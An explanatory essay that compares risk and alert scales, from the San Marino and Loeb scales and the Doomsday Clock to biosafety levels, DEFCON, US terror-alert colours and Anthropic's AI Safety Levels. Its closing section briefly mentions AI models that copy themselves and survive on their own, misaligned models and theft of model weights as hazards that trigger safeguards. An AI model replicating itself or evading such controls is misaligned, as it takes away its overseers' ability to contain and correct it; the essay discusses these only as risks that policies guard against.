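In November 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo telescope to send a message towards M13, a star cluster about 25,000 light-years away. The signal was about 100,000 times brighter than the Sun, so *I* is 5. A signal aimed at chosen stars has a *C* of 3, which makes the total 8. A radar pulse aimed at an asteroid also has an *I* of 5, but it contains no message, so *C* is 1 and the total is 6. According to the interstellar-travel blog Centauri Dreams, Shuch and Almár published the same totals. They gave 7 to messages sent from Evpatoria in Crimea between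 1999 and 2003.

The weights have little basis. Each step in *C* counts as much as a tenfold increase in strength, so sending a message to chosen stars instead of a bare radar pulse raises the score as much as making the pulse 100 times stronger. Shuch and Almár concede that there is "no analytical basis" for putting numbers on the character of a signal, and claim only that the categories are in the right order. Adding those numbers to a logarithm also requires the steps between categories to be the right size.

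Another fault of the San Marino scale is that it adds *I* and *C*, which is statistically valid only if the two are independent. Shuch and Riggs (2008) found a strong negative correlation between them in *Correcting for Interdependence of Terms in the San Marino Scale*. The figures in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) suggest a physical reason. If the first Evpatoria message were repeated for hours, listeners with telescopes like ours could detect it from 108 light-years away by adding up its energy over that time, but this would erase its content. They could read the content only within 3 light-years, which is closer than any star but the Sun.

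### Exposure without a known danger

The San Marino scale rates how noticeable a transmission makes us. It does not measure whether anyone is listening or what they would do. *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018) defines the value of a message as the chance of detection times the value of being detected, minus the cost. The San Marino index covers part of the chance of detection. The value of being detected could be positive or negative, and the paper argues that its sign is fundamentally undecidable. A higher index might therefore mean a greater danger or a greater benefit.

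The index also treats every transmission as if it were the first. Some researchers think the added hazard is small because the Earth is already visible. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) sets out their argument that any watchers could detect life here from the sunlight the Earth reflects. *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020) concludes that deliberate messages don't uniquely increase the risk.

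That argument is persuasive for a civilisation advanced enough to study our atmosphere, but not for one that only listens for radio. A narrow beam reaches only what lies in its path, so the Arecibo message doesn't lower the added hazard of a new message sent to a star on the other side of the sky. A second message to a star that has already received a strong one probably adds less hazard, yet its index would be the same.

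Shuch and Almár suggested that regulators ignore transmissions rated 1 or 2, judge those rated 3 to 8 case by case, and consider regulation or a temporary moratorium at 9 or 10. The disputed transmissions (the Arecibo message, the Evpatoria messages and planetary radar) all fall in the middle range, so the scale doesn't settle whether to regulate them.

The IAA SETI Permanent Committee adopted the San Marino scale as a tool for analysis in September 2007. The committee's document *The San Marino Scale* proposes one threshold for consultation and another for regulation, but gives no numbers for either. According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, there were still no guidelines in 2020 for sending messages before anyone had detected a reply. No one seems to have cancelled or changed a transmission because of its rating.

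### The Loeb scale and 3I/ATLAS

Astronomers have identified three objects passing through the Solar System from other stars: 1I/'Oumuamua in 2017, 2I/Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in 2025. The Rubin Observatory may find another every few months. *The Loeb Scale* (2025), by Omer Eldadi, Gershon Tenenbaum and the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, proposes rating such objects from 0 to 10, again on the Torino model. Level 0 is an ordinary natural body. *Quantitative Mapping of the Loeb Scale* (Trivedi and Loeb, 2025) describes levels 8 to 10 as confirmed technological artefacts that might endanger humanity.

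Borisov, which looked like a normal comet, was rated 0, while 3I/ATLAS was rated 4 because its raters considered some of its properties anomalous. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026) explains that level 4 calls for a documented plan for further tests, and that the levels are not probabilities of artificial origin. It also notes that observations have established cometary activity on 3I/ATLAS.

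A reader who knows the Torino scale could misunderstand this 4, since Torino level 4 requires at least a 1% chance of a collision. On Rio 2.0, *Q* for 3I/ATLAS might be 7, with 4 points for distance, 2 for an artefact that we could study and 1 for senders who might know about us. Many groups have observed it, so *A* and *B* are both 10. *C* is only 4, even if the only natural explanations are rare or poorly understood phenomena. That makes *J* 4, δ 0.001 and *R* 0.007, which rounds to 0. The two scales measure different things, but both give a whole number from 0 to 10.

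Other astronomers objected to having a separate scale for interstellar objects at all. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) calls one "premature". It points out that the Rio scale already serves a similar purpose for signs of technology in general, and that anomalies could appear in many properties, so searches should look broadly for outliers. Only three interstellar objects are known, so astronomers can hardly say yet what a normal one looks like.

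## The Doomsday Clock: a number set by judgement

The Doomsday Clock has no published rules, unlike the scales described so far, whose rules raters sometimes apply loosely. Each January, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* announces how many minutes or seconds remain until a symbolic midnight. The *Bulletin* is a magazine and nonprofit founded in 1945 by scientists from the project that built the first atomic bombs. In January 2026 it announced 85 seconds, the closest to midnight so far.

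The clock's first setting was an aesthetic choice, not a measurement. In 1947 the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the last quarter of a clock face for the cover of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight because, according to the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*, "it suited my eye". The clock became a rating two years later, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hand to three minutes to midnight.

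### How the board decides

Rabinowitch consulted scientists and policy experts, but he alone decided every setting until he died in 1973. The Bulletin's board of directors then took over. In 2008 the directors split into two bodies, one of which, the Science and Security Board, now sets the clock. Its 18 members have backgrounds in fields such as diplomacy, military history and nuclear science, and meet twice a year, according to UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. They also consult a separate Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates.

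The members set the clock without a formula. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, said in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that they judge whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Board of Sponsors, said in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* that they examine and discuss each threat at great length and converge on a number that is "frankly arbitrary". The members don't give a probability for any setting or a date by which the catastrophe might happen.

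Until 2007 the clock formally covered only nuclear war. That year the board added climate change and new technologies, including those in the life sciences. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) also discusses artificial intelligence, disinformation and "mirror life" (synthetic cells built from mirror images of natural molecules). The statement treats the rise of autocracy as worsening the other threats, not as an existential threat in itself.

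These are the main turning points and every setting since 2023.

| Year | Time to midnight | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | None, the artist chose it by eye |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet tests of hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War, deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear danger, climate change, disinformation |
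| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear danger and climate change, made worse by disinformation and leaders who rejected negotiation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Mostly the war in Ukraine |
| 2024 | 90 seconds | No change |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course on the main threats |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | More aggressive and nationalistic major powers, collapse of international agreements |

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has moved the clock 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight, and last moved it away from midnight in 2010. The clock still stood at 85 seconds to midnight in the Bulletin's *November 2026* issue (2026), and Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026) gives January 2027 as the expected date of the next announcement.

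### What a few seconds mean

A reader can infer from the 2026 setting of 85 seconds that 18 well-informed people think the world became more dangerous during 2025, but not how much more dangerous they think it became. The clock's seconds aren't a unit of danger, so 85 seconds need not mean twelve times the danger of 17 minutes, even though 17 minutes is twelve times as long. Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* complains of the clock's "faux precision".

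Krauss told The New Republic that a difference of ten seconds is not significant in itself and that people should look at the direction of the change. Yet the board moved the clock by one second in 2025 and asked readers to take even that as a sign of extreme danger.

The size of a move also depends on how much room is left. Krauss acknowledged that "the real estate is shrinking" and expected smaller steps as the clock nears midnight, because people want some time to remain. The board moved the clock by ten seconds in 2023 and by one second in 2025, but this doesn't mean the earlier news was ten times as bad.

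The clock has much more room to move away from midnight. It was designed with a range of 15 minutes, but in 1991 the board set it beyond that limit. The editorial explaining the decision, republished as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (2023), cites a founder's remark that 15 minutes was all anyone thought would be needed in their lifetimes. The board can't extend the scale past midnight in the same way. At four seconds a year, the clock would reach midnight in about 21 years, so the board will have to keep making the steps smaller or accept a form of saturation.

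### What "midnight" means

In the early years, midnight meant nuclear war. Climate change has no such moment, and Bronson has conceded that it is much harder to say what counts as before and after midnight. She thinks the image still works because the climate has tipping points from which it can't return.

News reports in January 2026 defined midnight differently. CNN's *Doomsday Clock 2026* (Rogers, 2026) described it as the moment when people will have made the Earth uninhabitable. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reported that the Earth was closer than ever to "destruction". The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) described midnight as a point of extreme global danger rather than an actual apocalypse. By that definition, the clock should arguably have reached midnight already, since the board had described the danger as extreme a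 year earlier.

The Daily Beast also called the new setting a "harrowing calculation", although Krauss and Bronson say it isn't a calculation. There seems to be no published research on what ordinary readers think midnight means. But if journalists with the official statement in front of them disagree about its meaning, the clock does badly on the third test, which is whether a scale is hard to misread.

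### Seven minutes during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy later put the odds of all-out war at between one in three and even. The clock had stood at seven minutes to midnight since 1960, and it did not move during the crisis. Its next move was away from midnight, to 12 minutes. The Spectator's *What's moved the Doomsday Clock the most?* (2023) dates this move to a few months after the crisis, while the Bulletin's own timeline puts it a year after. The history blog Airminded remarked in *Five to* (2007) that, judging by the clock alone, the 1960s look like the sanest period before the early 1990s.

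Chivers (2020), in *It's time for the doom mongers to clock off*, is one of the clock's harshest critics, but he doesn't blame the Bulletin for failing to move the hands during the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis ended too quickly for the Bulletin to respond, and its most dangerous episode became public only many years later. The captain of a Soviet submarine had wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

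The clock is better understood as a yearly opinion about trends than as an alarm. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 ended too quickly for the clock to be moved, but speed isn't the only reason it stands still in a crisis. Bronson told The Walrus that the Bulletin can move the clock at any time, and that the board chose not to when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 because it had already taken the rising tensions into account. The following January, the board moved the clock ten seconds closer to midnight, largely because of the war.

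The more serious problem is that the Bulletin compares the present with old settings it hasn't corrected. When a nuclear accident turns out to be worse than it first seemed, INES raters change the level. But the Bulletin's timeline still shows seven minutes to midnight for October 1962, even though historians now know how close nuclear war came. In 2020 the board nevertheless announced that the world was more dangerous than it had ever been, "even at the height of the Cold War".

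Krauss's advice to look at the clock's direction doesn't help with "closest ever", which is a claim about its level. The claim compares one editor's view of nuclear war in 1953 with a board's view of several threats in 2026. Chivers thinks it is plainly false. The clock was set 20 seconds further from midnight in 1953 than in 2020, yet he considers the problems of 2020 nowhere near as deadly as the first hydrogen bombs in the hands of two hostile superpowers.

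### Adding unlike threats

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people within hours. Climate change does its damage over decades, and Chivers points out that the central scientific estimates are of millions of deaths, not extinction. Synthetic mirror life doesn't exist yet. The board combines these threats into a single clock time without saying how many seconds each contributes.

Because the clock combines several threats into one time, opposite changes can cancel out. If a new treaty halved nuclear arsenals while the climate outlook worsened, the clock might stay where it was, and a reader who saw only the time would miss both changes. In 2015 the board noted modest progress on climate change but still moved the clock two minutes closer to midnight.

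The Bulletin's statements suggest a reason for combining the threats in one number, which is that they are connected. Disinformation, for example, makes it harder for governments to deal with either nuclear weapons or the climate. This is a good reason for the same experts to discuss the threats together, but they could still publish a separate judgement on each. The full statement already gives detailed reasons for each area, so this would take little extra work.

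### A call to attention

The Bulletin's main defence is that critics expect the wrong thing from the clock. Krauss said the clock is meant to alert people to dangers they don't normally consider, because governments won't act unless the public is concerned. He compared it to the inexact analogies that physicists use to explain dark energy. Bronson, in Nextgov's *Shrugging Toward Doomsday* (2018), said the clock lets ordinary people have real conversations about enormously complicated issues. The magazine gave a disclaimer as early as 1949, when Rabinowitch first moved the clock. It told Americans that it was not advising them "that doomsday is near", only that they had reason to be deeply alarmed.

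The clock has clearly succeeded in attracting attention. It gets worldwide news coverage every January and has appeared in songs, comics and television series. Few people would open a long report on nuclear policy, but some of those who see the clock presumably go on to read the board's reasons.

But the defence doesn't cover every claim made for the clock. Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's current president, calls it a tool for communicating "how close we are to destroying the world", which sounds like a measurement. Robert Rosner, a former chair of the board, compares it to a canary in a coal mine. Miners trusted canaries because the birds reacted to gas, so an alarm of this kind is useful only if it responds to the danger. Chivers also objects that the announcement gets coverage because it sounds scientific. It would probably get less if the Bulletin told every reporter that the number was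 arbitrary.

It is also unclear what the attention achieves. The 2026 statement asks the United States and Russia to resume talks on limiting their arsenals, Congress to support renewable energy, and the three largest military powers to discuss AI in nuclear command systems. But these requests don't depend on the clock's setting and would have made sense at 89 seconds or at three minutes. No government has agreed to do anything when the clock reaches a given time, so the clock fails the test for action.

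The Bulletin relies instead on citizens to put pressure on their leaders. By its own account, the major powers ignored the 2025 warning and became more aggressive. The clock may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what they would have done without it. Krauss accepted that the clock will leave some people too frightened or depressed to do anything, while others will get angry and vote or march. Research reported in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) found that people's beliefs about how the world will end affect whether they want to prevent global crises or ignore them. The study wasn't about the clock, but it suggests that the same announcement could have opposite effects on different readers.

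### Stating a probability instead

An alternative is to ask people for a probability, as the forecasting website Metaculus does for human extinction. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), its users' mean forecast in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of the 5 percentage points.

| | Doomsday Clock | Metaculus forecast |
|---|---|---|
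| Result in 2026 | 85 seconds to midnight | 5% |
| Event | Global catastrophe, loosely defined | Human extinction or near-extinction |
| Deadline | None | 2100 |
| Who judges | A board of 18 experts | Users of the website |
| Share of each threat | Not stated | About 3 of the 5 points from AI |

A reader can do much more with the 5% than with the clock. Spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, it is about one chance in 1,400 a year. The reader can also compare it with other estimates, after checking what each one covers. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. That is more than three times the Metaculus figure, but Ord also counted an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia, so the two estimates may be closer than they look. Nobody can tell from Ord's estimate whether he would set the clock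 at 85 seconds or at 30. A rise from 5% to 6% also means the same thing in any year, unlike a one-second move of the clock.

Probabilities would also have reflected the Cuban missile crisis better than the Clock did. The danger lasted less than two weeks, but Kennedy estimated the chance of nuclear war as at least one in three, which would stand out in any series of yearly estimates. Although he gave his estimate afterwards, a probability can be revised when new facts emerge without changing what the other numbers in the series mean.

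But a stated probability has its own false precision. Human extinction has no precedent from which to calculate a rate, and experts' estimates for AI alone run from 0% to almost 100%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability is informative only when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear. Two people who say 5% and 50% may be imagining different safeguards. The forecast also can't be scored in the usual way, because nobody would be left to score it if humanity died out. Forecasters can at least build a track record on smaller questions with earlier deadlines, which the clock's board can't do with settings in seconds.

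The 5% figure also lacks most of what makes the clock effective. It doesn't come with a list of requests to governments, many people would take a 5% chance by 2100 as good news, and few newspapers would put a rise to 6% on the front page.

Before each announcement, board members could privately estimate the chance of a nuclear war in the next ten years, and the Bulletin could publish the median and range beside the clock. Readers would then know whether a four-second move reflected a large change in the members' estimates or hardly any.

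## Levels that prescribe precautions: biosafety levels and DEFCON

Each biosafety or DEFCON level prescribes what people should do rather than rating the danger, unlike the Doomsday Clock, which expresses a judgement about danger and requires no action.

### What each biosafety level adds

US laboratories take their four biosafety levels from a manual that the CDC and the National Institutes of Health first published in 1984. Each level includes the requirements of the one below. The table condenses *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021), a guide to the manual's sixth edition from the biosafety association ABSA International. A biosafety cabinet is a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne droplets away from the person working at it.

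| Level | Suitable for | Practices added | Equipment and building added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Well-known microbes that don't consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, care with needles, disinfection of work surfaces | Gloves, adequate lighting |
| 2 | Microbes that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access, a health programme for staff | Biosafety cabinet for work that may splash or create an aerosol |
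| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Controlled access, live material opened only in a cabinet, yearly tests of the facility | Two self-closing doors in a row, inward airflow, hands-free sink, respirators where needed |
| 4 | Microbes that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment, and related ones of unknown risk | Change of clothes on entry, shower on exit, daily checks of life support | Air-supplied suits, airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

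Biosafety levels rank laboratories by the protection they provide. That usually matches the danger of the microbes inside, but level 4 is also for microbes that nobody understands yet. A chart from North Dakota State University puts close relatives of known level 4 microbes at level 4 until there are enough data to move them. A level 4 rating can therefore mean that the microbes are deadly or that scientists are being careful until they know more.

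Anyone with access to the building can check most of these requirements. An inspector can count the doors, test which way the air flows and look up the date of the last yearly test.

### Risk groups for organisms

Microbes have their own risk groups, also numbered 1 to 4. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* lists the main considerations as a microbe's ability to infect, the severity of the disease, and whether prevention and treatment exist. Group 1 microbes are unlikely to make a healthy person ill. Group 2 microbes can cause disease but are unlikely to spread through the community. Microbes in groups 3 and 4 cause serious disease, which doctors can usually prevent or treat for group 3 but usually can't for group 4.

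A risk group rates the hazard of a biological agent, while a biosafety level specifies the containment for working with it, so the two numbers can differ. In July 2021, the British Health and Safety Executive's *Approved List of biological agents* put SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in group 3 but allowed some work with it, such as testing swabs without growing the virus, at containment level 2. Such testing involves far less virus than growing it in cells.

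A virus's group can also depend on the strain. A presentation from the University of Hong Kong lists yellow fever with the group 4 viruses, but notes that it is really in group 3 and that the weakened vaccine strain is in group 2.

Some laboratories don't fit a single level. Under guidance from Florida State University, staff may do certain routine diagnostic work in a level 2 facility if they follow level 3 practices, restrict access while they work, draw air into the room and vent it outdoors. Such a laboratory takes more precautions than level 2 requires, but its building doesn't meet the level 3 standard.

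A biosafety level sets out the precautions a laboratory has to take. If air flows out of a level 3 laboratory instead of in, the laboratory does not meet its level, and an engineer can find the fault and fix it. A risk group is an estimate of how dangerous a microbe is, so if a group 2 microbe turns out to kill healthy adults, the estimate was wrong, and inspecting the laboratory would not have revealed the error.

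### Why WHO dropped the fixed levels

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) abandoned the numbered risk groups for microbes and biosafety levels for laboratories that earlier editions had used. WHO explains that using both led people to believe that each risk group corresponds directly to a biosafety level, so that a group 3 microbe always needs a level 3 laboratory.

WHO's main objection is that the microbe is only part of the risk. A vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. Their chance of contact depends on the procedure and their competence. WHO cites a review of recent laboratory infections, most of which came from human error rather than equipment failure. People had worn the wrong protective gear or none, pricked themselves with needles, or had too little training. Biosafety levels are most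 precise about doors and ventilation, which were not the usual cause of these infections.

WHO also wanted precautions that countries with little money could afford and maintain. With modern genetic tests, laboratories often don't need to grow large quantities of a microbe, so one that only diagnoses patients may not need an expensive building.

Under the new approach, a laboratory first gathers information about the microbe, the procedure, the equipment and the staff. It then estimates how likely an exposure or release is and how bad the consequences would be, decides how much risk is acceptable, chooses precautions to get below that, and reviews them later. The precautions come in three tiers:

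- *Core requirements* apply to every laboratory.
- *Heightened control measures* are options for work that the core requirements can't make safe enough.
- *Maximum containment measures* are for work in which an accident could be catastrophic.

WHO still has ranked tiers, but the middle one is more like a list of options than a fixed set of requirements. Two laboratories with "heightened" measures may have quite different equipment, even if both have chosen well.

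This is probably safer when the people who assess the risks are good at it, but it makes the precautions harder for outsiders to check. An inspector can check a level 3 laboratory against a list. In a laboratory with heightened measures, the inspector also has to judge whether the risk assessment was sound, because the precautions depend on it.

The United States, whose biosafety levels were the model for Anthropic's AI safety levels, kept all four, but the CDC agrees with much of WHO's reasoning. In its foreword, the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* calls risk assessment the core principle and says that no single document can cover every combination of risks and precautions. It also stresses that it is advisory, while acknowledging that some people use it as a regulation. Keeping the levels alongside risk assessment seems a reasonable compromise,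 because the fixed levels give inspectors something to check and the risk assessment can still require more precautions.

### DEFCON

The Pentagon devised DEFCON, short for "defense readiness condition", in 1959 so that US forces would raise their alert levels in a coordinated way, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts*. Its downward numbering is easy to misread for anyone used to hurricane categories. The detailed orders vary between commands, but in outline the levels are:

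| Level | Readiness |
|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Normal peacetime readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | More intelligence gathering and tighter security |
| DEFCON 3 | Forces readier than normal |
| DEFCON 2 | A further increase, just short of the maximum |
| DEFCON 1 | Maximum readiness for war |

A DEFCON level describes only the readiness of military forces, though popular accounts often describe it as a measure of danger. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), for example, calls it a ranking of the perceived nuclear threat. Commanders usually raise readiness because they perceive a threat, so it is often fair to infer a perceived threat from increased readiness.

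Different forces can also be at different levels at the same time. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 for the first time. Most other commands went to DEFCON 3, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition*. Strategic Air Command kept some of its B-52 bombers in the air, ready to strike the Soviet Union.

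The US military raised its DEFCON alert within days during the Cuban missile crisis, which never moved the Doomsday Clock. The Soviet Union agreed on 28 October to withdraw its missiles, but Strategic Air Command stayed at DEFCON 2 until mid-November. Commanders had good reason to wait until the missiles were leaving, but during those weeks the level was a poor guide to the chance of war.

### Readiness as a threat

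Unlike an asteroid, whose course doesn't depend on its Torino level, an adversary can react to a change in DEFCON level, or at least to the visible military activity that follows. Bombers in the air and crews on standby are harder to destroy in a surprise attack, but they can also launch one sooner. The other side can't easily tell which purpose the commanders intend. It may raise its own readiness as a precaution, which then looks to the first side like preparation for war.

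American leaders used alerts to send signals. The National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), based on declassified records, concludes that the United States put its forces on alert almost routinely during the Cold War, ostensibly to deter adversaries or support diplomacy. On 25 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Nixon administration ordered DEFCON 3. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had written that his country might send troops to the region on its own, and the administration wanted to discourage him.

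A signal of this kind is easy to misunderstand. In October 1969, US forces went on alert. Some historians think President Nixon wanted to show that he would do whatever it took to end the Vietnam War. But *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011), from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the editors of the State Department's official history, who had access to classified files, found no definitive explanation. Soviet officers who noticed the alert at the time could hardly have been sure of its purpose.

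The US military has a separate term for the danger itself. The North American air defence command can declare an "air defense emergency", which means that an attack by aircraft or missiles is probable, imminent or under way. Unlike a DEFCON level, which prescribes how ready forces should be, this declaration can be false.

### The colour-coded terror alert

In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush created the Homeland Security Advisory System, a public scale meant both to rate the risk of terrorist attack and to trigger protective measures at each level. Its five colours ran from green for low risk through blue, yellow and orange to red for severe risk. The rating was supposed to reflect both the probability of an attack and its gravity.

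The first setting was yellow, officially a "significant" risk. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which took over the system in 2003, lists five periods when the whole country was at orange.

| Orange, nationwide | Days | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 24 September 2002 | 14 | Possible attacks on the anniversary of 11 September |
| 7 to 27 February 2003 | 20 | Reports of planned attacks on hotels and apartment buildings |
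| 17 March to 16 April 2003 | 30 | The coming invasion of Iraq |
| 20 to 30 May 2003 | 10 | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003 to 9 January 2004 | 19 | More intelligence about attacks around the holidays |

That makes 93 days in about nine years, or roughly 3% of the time. The national level was yellow the rest of the time. It never fell to blue or green, and it didn't change after January 2004. Flights had their own level, which went up in August 2006 after British police broke up a plot to bomb airliners. Flights from Britain were at red for three days, the only time the highest level was used, and all flights were still at orange in November 2010.

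A threat level that hardly changes can be accurate if the danger hardly changes either, but DHS had no way to show that the danger was steady. Its officials considered whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific and grave, and they told auditors that the decision about the level was "inherently judgmental and subjective".

### What officials were told to do

The General Accounting Office (GAO) investigates government spending for Congress. Its audit report *Homeland Security* (2004) explains that federal agencies had to write their own protective measures for each colour and carry them out when the level changed. States, cities and companies could choose whether to take part.

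GAO surveyed federal agencies and states about the three orange alerts from March 2003 onwards. Most agencies said they always operated at a high level of security, so the orange alerts changed little. Their most common response was to do more of what they already did, such as running security patrols more often. The extra cost ranged from about $190 a day at one agency to $3.7 million at another.

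Many agencies and states complained that they had too little information to choose sensible precautions. They wanted to know what kind of attack to expect, where and when. The Transparency Policy Project, citing GAO's survey, reports that 16 of 24 federal agencies first learned of changes in the level from the media rather than from DHS.

Ordinary people got less guidance. The Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (August 2009) advised them to prepare an emergency kit, make a family plan and report anything suspicious. This advice is sensible at any level, so it gave them no reason to check whether the colour was yellow or orange.

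### When better security lowers the colour

A more basic fault was that a change in either the danger or the precautions could change the colour. In August 2004, DHS had unusually specific intelligence about al-Qaeda's interest in financial firms, and raised the level to orange for the financial sector in New York, northern New Jersey and Washington. In November it lowered the level again, citing permanent protective measures the firms had added since August rather than any loss of interest by al-Qaeda.

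DHS could defend this decision. A well-guarded bank is less likely to suffer a successful attack, so the risk had gone down. In WHO's laboratory manual, *initial risk* is the risk without precautions, and *residual risk* is what remains once they are in place. If the colours rated residual risk, the return to yellow was correct.

The colours were also supposed to tell people how many precautions to take, but residual risk is a bad guide to that. Suppose a bank hires guards at orange, the guards reduce the risk, and the level falls to yellow. If the bank then sends the guards home because yellow requires fewer, the risk goes back up. DHS avoided this in 2004 because the new measures were permanent, but the colour didn't show that, and a commuter who saw yellow might reasonably have concluded that the terrorist threat had passed.

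After bombers attacked London's transport system on 7 July 2005, DHS raised the alert level for US trains and buses to orange, while stating that it had no specific, credible information about an imminent attack in the United States. Extra vigilance was sensible, but orange officially meant a high risk of attack, so a passenger could easily have made the opposite mistake and taken the precaution as evidence of a plot.

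The colour also did not reliably show which precautions were in force. When the alert level for flights from Britain dropped from red to orange in August 2006, the ban on liquids in hand luggage stayed in place. After the national level returned to yellow in January 2004, DHS encouraged some cities, transit systems, and chemical and nuclear plants to keep their security high without assigning them a colour.

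Biosafety avoids most of this confusion by using two numbers, a risk group for the pathogen and a biosafety level for the laboratory. If a laboratory buys better cabinets, its biosafety level may go up, but the virus in its freezer stays in the same risk group.

### The 2009 review and the replacement

The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) reports the findings of a task force that reviewed the colours that year. The members concluded that the system had two audiences. It worked reasonably well for institutions such as police and fire departments, which had learned how to respond through constant contact with DHS, but it had done a poor job of giving the public useful and credible information.

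The task force split evenly on whether to keep colours or any other levels. If DHS kept them, the members wanted three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal state. They had noticed that the level went up more readily than it came down, so they wanted officials to have to justify keeping it high. They also recommended alerts for particular places or industries, with steps for the public to take and an explanation after each alert ended.

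The system was seven years old by then, and the department's own advisers had different impressions of the current level. Harold Schaitberger, a member of the council, said during the call that New York, Washington and probably most big cities seemed to have been at "permanent orange" since 2001. The chairman, William Webster, replied that he thought most of the country was still at yellow.

In April 2011, DHS replaced the colours with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no permanent national level. DHS issues an alert when it has information about a credible threat. Sacramento Ready's *The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS)*, a county guide for residents, explains that each alert has an expiry date. The Secretary of Homeland Security can extend an alert but has to announce the extension, so a warning can no longer stay in force for years just because nobody lowers it.

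## AI developers' safety levels and capability thresholds

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling models that might become dangerous. The policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on biosafety levels, at first used one number for both a model and its safeguards. ASL-1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program, ASL-2 included Claude, ASL-3 covered more dangerous models, and ASL-4 was not yet defined.

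Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Date | Main change to levels or thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A level describes both a model and its safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | A level describes safeguards only, and capability thresholds trigger it |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for state weapons programmes, AI research threshold split in two |
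| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Arguments for safety replace levels for future models |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | None, changes to oversight only |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New wording for AI research |

### Levels for safeguards

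The 2024 revision of Anthropic's policy separated hazard from precautions, as biosafety already did. A capability threshold described what a model could do, much as a risk group describes a microbe, and an AI Safety Level (ASL) described the precautions. These are the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

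| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards required |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons | ASL-3 |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially help a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 expected, details to follow |
| AI R&D-4 | Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned models are acceptable |
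| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security |

Separating capability thresholds from safety levels was sensible, but readers could now wrongly assume that a threshold's number matched the safety level it required. A model that reached AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security, while one that reached CBRN-4 would need ASL-4.

Each ASL has a deployment standard, which limits what users can get a model to do, and a security standard, which protects the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights need protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without any restrictions. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, ASL-3 security should stop determined attackers who don't work for a state, and ASL-4 security would have to stop states.

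In 2023, Anthropic automatically required stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, it decided that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, didn't justify ASL-3 and would only lead to more tests.

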